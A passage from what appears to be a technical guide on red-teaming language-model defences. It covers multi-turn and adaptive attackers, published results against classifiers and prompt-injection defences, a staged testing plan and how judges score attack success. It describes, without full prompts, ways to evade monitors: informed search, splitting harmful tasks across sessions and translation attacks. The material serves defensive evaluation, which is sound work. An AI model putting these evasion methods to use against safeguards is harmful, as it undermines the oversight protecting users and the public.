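A tester who stopped after one round would have called all three targets nearly immune. The rates were still rising at round 15, so they are not upper limits.

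Part of such a rise could come from more attempts rather than learning. Jain and colleagues checked this on three scenarios by giving some attackers 15 attempts without showing them their earlier messages or the target's replies. Those attackers won none of 36 battles, while attackers that could see the history won 13 of 36. The sample is small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

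In the standard version of the benchmark, each round opens a fresh session, so only the attacker remembers earlier rounds. The attack is therefore a campaign of up to 15 one-message conversations, which is realistic for someone who keeps opening new chats or sending new documents. This setup can't test a defence that tracks how a single conversation develops, because each conversation has only one message.

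When the researchers let the targets keep the earlier rounds, ASR fell from 57.4% to 31.5% over 54 battles in each condition. It was 14.8% when the attacker's instructions also took the retained dialogue into account. Salmani and Lewis instead found that replies became less safe as the history grew. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but a tester can't assume that memory always helps the attacker, because the target may also become warier if it can see earlier failed attempts.

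The choice of attacker model mattered a lot. In the research paper scenario, the attacker writes the author's rebuttal and tries to get a rejected paper accepted. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Gemini attacker succeeded in 15 of 20 battles, Opus in 11 and GPT-5.4 in none, so a tester using only GPT-5.4 would have missed the weakness.

Using all three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as using the best single attacker, but it took three times as many battles, so it found fewer per battle. The better reason to use all three is that different attackers expose different weaknesses.

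Small samples can also hide weaknesses. In a scenario about a game merchant, the Opus attacker won none of its five battles against Gemini in the main experiment, but won 10 of 15 in a later experiment against the same model with the original prompt. Either the first result was due to chance or something had changed between the runs.

### Ten thousand scripts

Live attackers need new model calls for every test, which limits how many goals a tester can cover. To cover more goals, *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write complete scripts of two to six messages. It tried them on several other models and kept the scripts that usually succeeded and stayed close to the original goal. This produced 10,389 scripts for 2,665 distinct goals.

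The number of goals matters more than the number of conversations. RedQueen, an earlier collection, puts 1,400 goals into 40 templates to make 56,000 conversations, but Song and colleagues counted only 656 distinct goals.

Because the messages are fixed, the scripts carry the same risk as any message replay. Song and colleagues checked whether the conversations still made sense. With GPT-4.1-mini as the target, a model rated the flow of the scripted conversations at 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.88 for an attack that generated messages live. With Llama-3.1-8B, the scripts scored 0.71 and the live attack 0.76. The scripted conversations seem about as coherent as live ones, but a conversation can flow naturally even when the attacker ignores an opening that a live attacker would have used.

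Keeping only successful scripts also changed the mix of subjects in the collection. Fraud made up 20.2% of the original goals but only 8.7% of the final scripts, while risky medical, legal or financial advice rose from 8.2% to 24.8%. An average ASR over the collection therefore gives extra weight to the subjects on which the screening models were weakest. Testers can correct for this by reporting ASR separately for each subject or by weighting each subject by its share of the original goals.

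Song and colleagues used the scripts to test two defences made for multi-turn attacks. X-Boundary adds trained components to the target, so they could test it only on an open model, while NBF-LLM also works with closed ones:

| Target | No defence | NBF-LLM | X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 71.0% | 19.4% | Not possible |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.1% | 24.0% | 18.1% |

Both defences stopped most of the attacks and did better on computer intrusion than on risky advice. A determined attacker would probably achieve higher ASRs, since these scripts were fixed before they were run against either defence. The comparison covers only attacks, so it doesn't show how many harmless conversations the defences would have blocked.

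### When the attacker fails

A live attacker that doesn't work properly makes every defence look good. The simplest failure is refusal. Most capable chat models have had safety training, and many decline to write attacks. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports that GPT-4 refused about 85% of such requests in preliminary experiments. If an attacker refuses 85% of its campaigns and succeeds in 40% of the rest, the measured ASR is $0.15 \times 40\% = 6\%$, and a reader could mistake the attacker's refusals for resistance by the target.

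Owiredu-Ashley therefore trained a model to act as the attacker. It also failed, but in a different way, which the paper calls attacker drift. In preliminary runs of 30 turns, the attacker gradually abandoned its goal after about turn 15 and copied the target's friendly tone. By turns 20 to 30, it was thanking the target for its thoughtful insights. Owiredu-Ashley's explanation is that the attacker had trained only on single messages, so a long history of polite replies led it to write more of them. This is plausible, but no experiment tested it.

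The main experiment had only 15 conversations, one for each pairing of five goals with three targets, and none ran longer than ten turns. The attacker succeeded in four, three of them on the first turn, so the experiment provides little evidence about sustained pressure. It also doesn't show how common drift is, because the drift appeared in earlier, longer runs, and Owiredu-Ashley shortened the conversations and told the attacker not to mirror the target before the main experiment.

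The attacker still refused three times, always in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that Gemini's own refusals may have triggered what remained of the attacker's safety training. The attacker refused in only three of roughly 41 turns against Gemini, so this probably changed little. In a larger test, though, the same effect could favour a defence that refuses often, since each refusal would make the attacker more likely to give up, whereas a person wouldn't be put off. In *ADVERSA*, a shorter version of the paper, Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues argue that testers should report attacker failures instead of treating them as noise.

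*Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes simulated users without harmful aims as also being hard to control and prone to losing track of their goals in long conversations. Repetition is another risk, because an attacker that uses ten turns to reword the same request has tried only one idea.

### Checking the attacker first

Testers can look for these failures before running the attacker against the defence. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), which studies how chatbots affect people, had five experts rate six candidate user simulators for realism without knowing which model was which, then used the chosen simulator for every target. An attacker needs a similar trial, with more attention to whether its attacks can succeed.

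The tester first measures the attacker's ASR on the undefended target. As with held-out families, if the attacker rarely succeeds there, a low ASR with the defence is almost no evidence that the defence works. If the undefended target resists nearly every attack, the tester can try the attacker on a weaker model. Success there shows that the attacker works, but not that it is strong enough for the real target.

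Goal retention should be checked late in the conversation, when drift is most likely. Early messages reveal little about the goal because a gradual attack is supposed to start innocently. A person or model can read the attacker's last few messages, without seeing the target's replies, and choose which of several possible goals they serve. Song and colleagues used a measure that takes less work, the similarity in meaning between the whole script and its goal. It averaged 0.83 for scripts of two to six messages and 0.78 for scripts of seven to ten, which were longer than those the generator had mainly trained on. The measure can flag scripts that have strayed, but it may also give higher scores to attackers that state their goal bluntly.

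For diversity, the same researchers measured how evenly the attacks cover $K$ categories. If $p_i$ is the share of attacks in category $i$, the score is

$$D = \frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} -p_i \log p_i.$$

$D$ is 1 when every category has an equal share and 0 when all the attacks fall into one. Their collection scored 0.94 over 26 subjects of harm, and four earlier ones scored between 0.68 and 0.84. But a collection can cover every subject with a single attack mechanism, so a tester should calculate $D$ for mechanisms too. If 97% of the shop's attacks were gradual haggling and three other mechanisms had 1% each, $D$ would be only 0.12.

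To judge how varied a set of attacks is, testers should compare the conversations themselves, counting near-identical ones as one, as well as counting named strategies. Zhang and colleagues found that repeated runs of one fixed strategy, with some randomness in the wording, eventually succeeded about as often as a pool of separately planned strategies.

Finally, the attacker needs the same budget with and without the defence, including the same limit on message length. The tester must decide beforehand what the attacker may do after a monitor ends a conversation. If the undefended target allows ten turns, and a monitor ends the conversation at turn three with no restart allowed, the attacker also loses seven turns. That loss is a real benefit of the defence only if actual attackers can't open a new chat. The tester should count turns lost to the attacker's refusals towards the budget and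 report their number for each target. Dropping campaigns that contain refusals would bias the result if the attacker refuses the most harmful goals most often.

Attacks can also differ in how much preparation they get before the test begins. With one attempt per goal against GPT-4.1-mini, Song and colleagues' scripts had an ASR of 71.0%, compared with 49.9% for X-Teaming and 38.0% for ActorAttack, two live methods that normally try several strategies. However, the scripts had already passed screening against four other models, and the live attacks had not. A fair comparison would count that screening towards the scripts' budget, or give the live attacks similar preparation on the same four models.

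## Testing against attackers who adapt to the defence

An adaptive attacker changes its method to suit the defence. Many multi-turn attackers react to the target's replies but use the same method against every defence. For example, an adaptive customer who notices that the kitchenware shop's monitor ends any conversation containing the word "discount" would avoid the word and ask the bot to match a rival's price.

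### Why a fixed set of attacks is not enough

The argument for adaptive testing has three premises:

1. Attackers can observe a defence. They usually see whether it blocked them, and they may have read a paper describing it.
2. They can use what they observe to search for weak points.
3. Worst-case safety depends on the best attack that anyone finds, because attackers can reuse it and share it.

Let $s(a, D)$ be the share of campaigns in which attack $a$ succeeds against defence $D$, and let $\mathcal{A}_B$ be the set of attacks that someone could find with budget $B$. The worst-case attack success rate (ASR) is

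$$W_B(D) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_B} s(a, D).$$

A fixed collection $F$ contains only some of those attacks, so the highest ASR in $F$ can't exceed $W_B(D)$ and may be far below it. A high ASR on the collection proves that the defence is weak, but a low one gives almost no information about the worst case. Adaptive testing explores more of $\mathcal{A}_B$, so it gives a better lower bound on $W_B(D)$, but still no upper bound. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the best result a defence can get is that a test fails to show it is broken.

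The premises hold better in some settings than in others. A job candidate who hides an instruction in a CV gets no reply to learn from, unless they can buy the same screening tool and practise on it. By contrast, Jain and colleagues let their attackers see the target's earlier replies and change approach between rounds. The third premise matters most when a single success does great harm. The kitchenware shop could reasonably accept a defence that one expert can beat, provided the expert doesn't publish the method.

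### Thirteen image defences

Even an adaptive test can mislead if the attack is badly designed. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences for image classifiers, all from leading machine learning conferences. By then nearly every new defence came with an adaptive test, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. The researchers still got past all thirteen, cutting accuracy on altered images well below the published figures, and found that most of the defences added no robustness.

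The new attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Many developers had tested their defence with an attack designed for an earlier one, without adapting it. Others had set the search to maximise a quantity that didn't track success, so even a perfect search could have returned a useless attack. The shop would make the same mistake if it scored attackers by how friendly the bot's replies were, since a friendly reply can still refuse a discount.

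One defence, k-Winners Take All, kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. Tiny changes to an image then made the output change abruptly, so attackers could not use gradients to work out which small change would help. This hid the network's weak points from gradient-based search but did not remove them.

For each defence, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and the code, guessed why the defence might fail, built an attack around that guess and revised it after each attempt. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, and they concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive testing. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen doesn't show how often published defences fail.

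### Twelve language model defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, raised the attack success rate above 90% for most of 12 published defences. They distinguish three levels of access. An attacker with full access can read the model's internal values, one with partial access sees the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs, and one with the least access sees only the finished text.

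The researchers searched for attacks in four ways. Gradient methods calculate which small changes to a text should help, though they are unreliable because words can't change by tiny amounts. Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model by rewarding it for getting closer to the goal. Evolutionary search keeps a pool of attempts and has a language model vary the promising ones. For the fourth method, more than 500 people looked for attacks in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

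Eight of the defences faced AgentDojo, whose planted instructions target an AI assistant doing office and travel tasks. The table compares AgentDojo's own fixed attack with the evolutionary search for five of them:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed → search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed → search | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 75% |
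| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so it couldn't show whether any defence helped. The search could, and its results suggest that Spotlighting, which uses special markers in the prompt to separate trusted from untrusted text, gave GPT-5 Mini some protection, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness. The search ran only once per task and its results vary between runs, so more runs are needed to confirm that Spotlighting helped.

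Attackers can do better when they know how a defence works, as tests of MELON show. MELON runs the assistant a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless summarising task. If the assistant takes the same actions again, the instruction for them probably came from planted text. With Llama-3.3-70B as the assistant, the search reached an ASR of 76% without information about how MELON works and 95% with a full description.

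Automated search and human participants attacked the same 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while the participants as a group succeeded in all of them. This comparison favours the participants, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario, while the search ran only once, with at most 800 queries. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, one reached 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Most individual submissions failed, and against MELON at most 2.4% succeeded on any model.

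### Objections to these results

No real attacker has unlimited computing power, so a defence that is very expensive to beat may be good enough. Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether the defences work, not how much it costs to break them, and that a defence which can be broken with a day of rented computing isn't secure in the way that a good cipher is. A stronger reply, based on their data, is that where the evolutionary search succeeded, it typically needed between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence, which a patient amateur could manage.

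The attackers' access is less realistic. In the attacks on filters, the search received each filter's confidence score, which a commercial service would normally hide. A service can also ban an account that is repeatedly flagged. The results therefore show that a well-informed attacker can find weaknesses quickly, but not how long an ordinary customer would take.

Nasr and colleagues also acknowledge that the ASRs are not comparable across all 12 defences, because they mostly kept each original paper's benchmark. A defence with an ASR of 100% on one set of tasks isn't necessarily worse than a defence with 95% on another. Comparisons within AgentDojo are fairer, but they have to include how well the assistant still does its ordinary tasks. PIGuard had the lowest ASR with Gemini, but the assistant completed only 39% of those tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it.

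A successful attack on a benchmark doesn't necessarily mean serious harm. For one defence, the attacker's goal was only to make the model print a set phrase. The researchers checked every successful attack by hand, which rules out scoring errors but doesn't measure severity. Some jailbreaks also make the model less capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Anthropic's filters, reports tests of two jailbreaks that disguise both the request and the reply. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce capability less, so this loss offers little lasting protection. Successful attacks are therefore limited evidence of real harm, but they still show that the original tests were too weak.

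### The best safeguard can depend on the attack

An adaptive test that uses only one kind of search can make the wrong defence look best. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training. They used 100 harmful requests and repeated each experiment three times. They ran two attacks, both of which adapted to the safeguard. One was a genetic search that combined ready-made sentences to put around the request. In the other, an attacker model read the target's reply and rewrote its prompt.

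| Safeguard | ASR, genetic search | ASR, attacker model | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Guard model (a separate classifier) | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% | 8% |

A developer who ran only the genetic search would keep the guard model and drop the system prompt, while one who ran only the attacker model might do the reverse. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of the attacker model's attempts failed against the guard, but 78% failed with no safeguard at all, so the guard hardly helped against this attacker.

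The genetic search tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per request and the attacker model 24, which probably explains most of the lower figures in the attacker model's column. With 720 tries, the attacker model might well have got past the system prompt too. The difference in tries can't explain the guard's result, though, because the attacker model did better against the guard with a thirtieth as many. Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that the guard detected the genetic search's ready-made sentences as a jailbreak, while the attacker model rewrote the request itself until it looked harmless.

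Fixed attacks were even more misleading about some of the other safeguards. The filter for improbable text blocked every prompt with a string of odd characters attached, but none of the fluent prompts from the genetic search. A probe on the model's activations blocked 89% of plain harmful requests, but none of those that the search had adapted to evade it.

Testing safeguards one at a time also overstated how well the whole system worked. When the researchers attacked the six safeguards other than the guard separately, 47% of requests got past all six, but the ASR was 57% when they attacked the six together. All seven together had an ASR of about 2%, hardly better than the guard alone, and refused 83% of harmless requests. The study covered only single-message attacks on two small models, so it gives no direct evidence about conversation monitors.

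### Constitutional Classifiers

A held-out test uses a family of attacks that is new to the defence but not tailored to it. An adaptive test shows whether an attacker who adapts to the defence can get past it within a given budget. A defence can do well on one test and badly on the other.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check a user's messages and the model's replies. They are trained on conversations that a language model wrote from a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a version designed to block chemical weapons information against jailbreaks that used techniques absent from its training data. The filters cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 86% to under 5%. The researchers chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset, so if that dataset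 included these test jailbreaks, the measured drop is slightly too large.

Anthropic then invited the public to try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a system with these filters. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the same work, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. One of them used a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly any question in the subject. A defence that stops 95% of unfamiliar attacks can still fail this way, because a determined attacker needs only one of the other 5%.

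The demo was easier to beat than a real service in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory, and Anthropic didn't update the filters during the week.

Good results in an adaptive test also may not carry over to other attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model did very well in an adaptive test with the genetic search, but let through far more attacks from a different family.

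An earlier prototype of Anthropic's filters had withstood attack for longer. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one. None got answers to all ten target questions that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result is weak evidence about filters that people could use. The best reports mostly exploited the grader, for instance with very long answers that picked up points through volume. One participant's report also revealed a fault that a test of the filters alone would have missed, because it lay outside them. The fault let through up to 128 more tokens (words or word fragments) after a filter had flagged a problem.

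Cunningham and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

| System | Queries by attackers | Vulnerabilities found | Per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, separate filters for messages and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
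| One filter that reads replies together with messages | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The final version refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and nobody found a universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours. This is a much more useful result than the prototype's, but the ranking is less certain than it looks because the final version's rate comes from a single discovery. If it had been no better than the previous generation, attackers would have found $198 \times 0.0187 \approx 3.7$ vulnerabilities on average and, assuming that discoveries are independent, one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and the prizes also changed between some of the tests.

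A long search by one group can miss what others would find. No participant in the prize programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but outside experts with automated tools did. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that automated search also produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers, which had largely withstood human attackers. Developing that attack took months of expert research, so it doesn't show that ordinary attackers could do the same.

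Testers nearly always get past a defence eventually, so the effort they need is more informative than whether they succeed. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's tests, Davies (2025) reported that every system had failed, but that the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months.

Test results also depend on what counts as a successful attack. Willison (2026) noted on his blog that in June 2026 Anthropic still said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its Claude Mythos model. Yet the US government had ordered the company to suspend access to the model after a jailbreak that Anthropic described as potentially narrow.

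### A test in four stages

Testers can keep costs down by starting with the cheapest attacks and going on only if the defence survives:

1. **Fixed attacks.** Run public collections and held-out families. If many succeed, the developers already have something to fix.
2. **Generic search.** Use automated attackers that see the target's replies but know nothing about the defence. Include at least two that work differently, since a guard model can stop one and miss the other.
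3. **Informed search.** Give the same attackers a full description of the defence and, in a separate run, its internal scores. Attack the complete system first, then its parts, to find out which one fails.
4. **People.** Recruit attackers with varied skills, give them the description and the automated tools, pay for success and record the hours they spend.

The attacks in stages 2 to 4 must be able to use whole conversations if the defence is a conversation monitor. Each stage also needs a run without the defence, with the same goals and budget. Suppose the kitchenware shop gets these results:

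| Stage | ASR, no defence | ASR, with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | 30% | 2% |
| Generic search | 60% | 6% |
| Informed search | 60% | 36% |
| People | 80% | 52% |

The monitor cuts the ASR to about a tenth in the second stage but only to six tenths in the third. The attackers, goals and budget were the same in both, so the monitor's extra protection in the second stage depended on customers not knowing how it works. The shop should find out what the informed attackers used. If they used a secret phrase in the monitor's instructions, keeping the phrase secret may help for a while. If they used the monitor's habit of keeping only the last 20 messages, any customer who sends enough messages could discover it by accident.

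The change from the third stage to the fourth is harder to interpret, because people differ from automated attackers in skill, effort and number of attempts. The stages are also ordered more by cost than by strength. People did better than automated search in the 29 shared scenarios, but automated search found universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's filters where almost everyone else had failed. A defence that survives the fourth stage may still fall to a better search, and the third stage is worth repeating with whatever the human attackers discovered.

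When an attack succeeds, developers should wait until the stage is over before repairing the monitor. Otherwise, the campaigns before and after the repair will test different defences. After a repair, the tester should add the successful attack to the set of fixed attacks and run the later stages with fresh searches and preferably some new people. The tester should also remeasure the false alarm rate, since the easiest repair is to make the monitor refuse more customers.

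## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

Every test described so far requires deciding whether each campaign succeeded. The kitchenware shop can check its till, but most testers have to decide whether a piece of text counts as success. Suppose the bot refuses a 40% discount and then mentions the staff code that would give one. The attack fails according to a judge that looks for refusals, but succeeds according to one that looks for useful help. The attack success rate (ASR) therefore depends on the choice of judge as well as on the defence.

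### What an ASR estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as an estimate, much as the survival rate in a drug trial is an estimate of survival among future patients. The quantity it estimates, called the estimand, comes from a threat model with three parts:

1. The success criterion $s$ says which results count as success for a given goal.
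2. The distribution of goals $\mathcal{D}$ says what attackers want and how often they want it.
3. The conditions $\mathcal{C}$ say what the attacker knows, can access and may spend.

For a campaign with goal $x$ that produces the conversations $H$ under conditions $\mathcal{C}$, the true success rate is

$$a = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\,s(H, x) = 1\,].$$

The shop might count an attack as successful if an order is confirmed at more than 10% off, take its goals from the discounts customers really ask for, and allow the attacker ten messages and no restarts. A tester never observes $a$ directly, and instead uses the judge's verdicts in place of $s$ and a list of test goals in place of $\mathcal{D}$.

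Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing attack success rates (ASRs). The quantities the ASRs are meant to estimate must be comparable, so that a difference between them would be meaningful, and each ASR must validly measure the quantity it is meant to estimate.

Their main example of success rates that measure different things comes from a 2023 paper that compared two attacks on Llama 2. One attack varied the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. It collected 8 replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model chose the most promising one. Its ASR was 89%. The other attack, GCG, got a single reply per request after its search had finished, and its ASR was 31%. These rates can't be compared directly because the 89% is roughly the chance that at least one of 392 replies succeeds, while the 31% is based on one reply. Even a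 request that works only 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

Researchers sent each of 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times, with highly random sampling and no jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a successful attack. The best of 17 published jailbreak methods had scored 88% on the same model, under a slightly different judge. Attackers should therefore get the same number of attempts with and without the defence.

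A bad list of goals makes a measurement invalid. Those 160 requests were meant to break AI companies' usage policies, but one was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break it in one case, arguably in seven and clearly not in two. A high ASR on such requests is weak evidence about safety. A higher ASR for one kind of harm than another also doesn't show that the target is weaker there, unless the goals are equally hard or reflect what real users ask.

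### How red-teaming papers define success

Few papers state their own success criterion. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Of these, 66 reported an ASR, but only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 took a definition from earlier work, 18 left it to the judging model, and 23 gave none. The search covered major conferences up to June 2025 and papers that call their work red teaming, so practice elsewhere may differ.

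Wan and colleagues then gave the same replies to eight automatic judges taken from those papers. The replies came from GCG attacks on two older models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, with 520 requests each. The first author also labelled all 1,040 replies by hand and found nearly equal success rates of 4.2% and 5.0%. The automatic judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One classifier gave Llama-2 a success rate more than twice that of Llama-3, while another gave the reverse.

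Some of the disagreement is about what harm means. The researchers distinguish compliance, whether the model did what the request asked, from consequence, whether the result could hurt anyone. Asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as parody. Other disagreements come from plain errors, such as flagging a refusal because it contains the word "bomb". The ASR also depends on the cutoff. When one judge scored replies from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successful attacks gave an ASR of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

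Large differences between attacks can persist whichever judge is used. A second attack, which disables refusals inside the model, scored at least 58 points above GCG with every judge. But the choice of judge can also reverse a ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small models. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic ranked first, with a 96.0% success rate, when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. It ranked last, with 2.7%, when a model checked whether the reply was specific and convincing. In a sample of 50 final replies from one of the models, 31 had only translated the request back into English.

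### Success across a conversation

Conversations raise questions that a single reply doesn't. A target can give part of what the attacker wants, give it in pieces, or refuse after it has already helped. Testers have three main ways to score this:

| What the bot does | Last reply only | Any single reply | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms the forbidden order at turn ten | Success | Success | Success |
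| Reveals the staff code at turn six, refuses at turn ten | Failure | Success | Success |
| Reveals half the code at turn four and half at turn eight | Failure | Failure | Success |
| Explains the returns policy and refuses the discount | Failure | Failure | Failure |

*SEMA-Auto* (2026), which presents a multi-turn attack, defends scoring only the last reply. If any turn can count, an attacker with ten turns gets ten chances, and the result should be compared with that of a single-message attacker who gets ten attempts. Scoring only the last turn counts each conversation as one attempt. This is a reasonable way to compare attack methods but a poor way to test a defence, because a customer who learned the staff code at turn six still has it after the refusal at turn ten. The extra chances are real, and stating the budget of turns is the right way to account for them.

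Scoring each reply separately catches a bot that reveals the code before refusing, but misses one that reveals the code in pieces across several replies. A test of a defence should therefore score the whole conversation against the attacker's goal and record the turn at which the attack first succeeded. If a monitor ends the conversation at turn seven, after the bot has revealed the code, the attack still counts as a success even though the monitor detected it.

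The tester also has to decide how much help counts as success, because even a refusal can contain a lot of it. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) has a separate grade for partial refusals, which decline or warn but still reveal something useful. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) records whether a reply began to supply the substance before declining, and whether the whole reply gave the user all of what they asked for, part of it, a safer alternative or nothing they asked for. Both schemes grade single replies, but a judge can apply the same criteria to a transcript.

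People also find partial help hard to classify. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 replies, and even after they settled their disagreements, 108 were ambiguous or partial. The sample deliberately included many replies that had divided automatic judges, so the usual share is probably lower. When a goal has several necessary parts, the tester can list them before the test and then mark which ones the target supplied. The shop's list might be the staff code, the till setting and the manager's approval. The tester could then count two of the three as success and publish the full counts so that readers can apply a stricter rule.

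An attack can also succeed through answers gathered from separate conversations. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) uses a model to split a harmful task into questions that look harmless, asks the target each one, and tests whether the answers together accomplish the task. No reply is harmful alone, so a judge that reads them separately would score every one as a failed attack. The tester should therefore give the judge everything the campaign produced across all sessions, and compare the result with what the attacker could achieve without splitting the task. In that benchmark, splitting raised misuse only modestly on computer security questions and more on biology questions.

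Splitting a task can also change why attacks fail. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) gave seven software agents harmful tasks, first whole and then as a series of harmless-looking steps. When the tasks were split, refusals fell and successes rose for all seven agents, and most of the remaining failures happened because the agents couldn't do the work. *Magnet* (2026), which compares attacks delivered in one turn, over many turns and across sessions, also separates refusals from failures in which the target lost the context. If 30 of the shop's 100 campaigns fail because the bot can't work out the discounted price, the defence didn't cause those failures, and they may disappear when the shop upgrades the model.

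### How judge errors change the ASR

Once the criterion is fixed, the judge can still misapply it. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it wrongly calls successes. A campaign can enter the ASR in two ways. It succeeds and the judge notices, with probability $\mathrm{TPR} \cdot a$, or it fails and the judge is fooled, with probability $\mathrm{FPR} \cdot (1-a)$. The expected ASR is the sum:

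$$E(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR} \cdot a + \mathrm{FPR} \cdot (1-a).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time against both of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The following error rates fit their figures:

| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 76% | 16% | $0.5 \times 76\% + 0.5 \times 16\% = 46\%$ |
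| System B | 50% | 90% | 30% | $0.5 \times 90\% + 0.5 \times 30\% = 60\%$ |

System B looks 14 points worse only because the judge labels its replies harmful more readily. The judge's overall accuracy is the same for both systems, so publishing it would not reveal the problem.

In Wan and colleagues' review of real replies, the HarmBench classifier recognised 17 of the 22 hand-labelled successes against Llama-2 but only 10 of the 26 against Llama-3. Most of the Llama-3 successes it missed were answers to requests for misinformation. It also wrongly flagged six Llama-2 replies and no Llama-3 replies. The classifier therefore gave Llama-2 a higher attack success rate (4.4%) than Llama-3 (1.9%), although the hand-labelled rate was slightly higher for Llama-3.

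An ASR can be nearly right even when most of the replies counted as successes are not successes. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 58 of the 1,040 replies (5.6%), close to the 48 successes (4.6%) found by hand, but only 13 of the flagged replies were among those 48.

When the true attack success rate is low, a judge's false positives usually outnumber the successes it misses, so it tends to make strong defences look weaker than they are. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%. It overstates every true rate below 75% and understates every true rate above that.

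Testers also have to measure the judge's error rates on the same unit as the attack success rate. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that mistakes 1% of failed replies for successes would wrongly count about 39.5% of goals as successes if it judged 50 failed replies per goal and its errors were independent. A tester who counts campaigns should therefore check the judge on complete campaigns.

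### Correcting the ASR

If the tester knows both error rates, recovering the true rate takes two steps. Subtracting the FPR from both sides of the equation gives $\mathrm{ASR} - \mathrm{FPR} = a\,(\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})$, and dividing gives

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{ASR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}.$$

For System A this is $(46 - 16)/(76 - 16) = 50\%$, and for System B it is $(60 - 30)/(90 - 30) = 50\%$. Epidemiologists have used the same formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is using an imperfect test.

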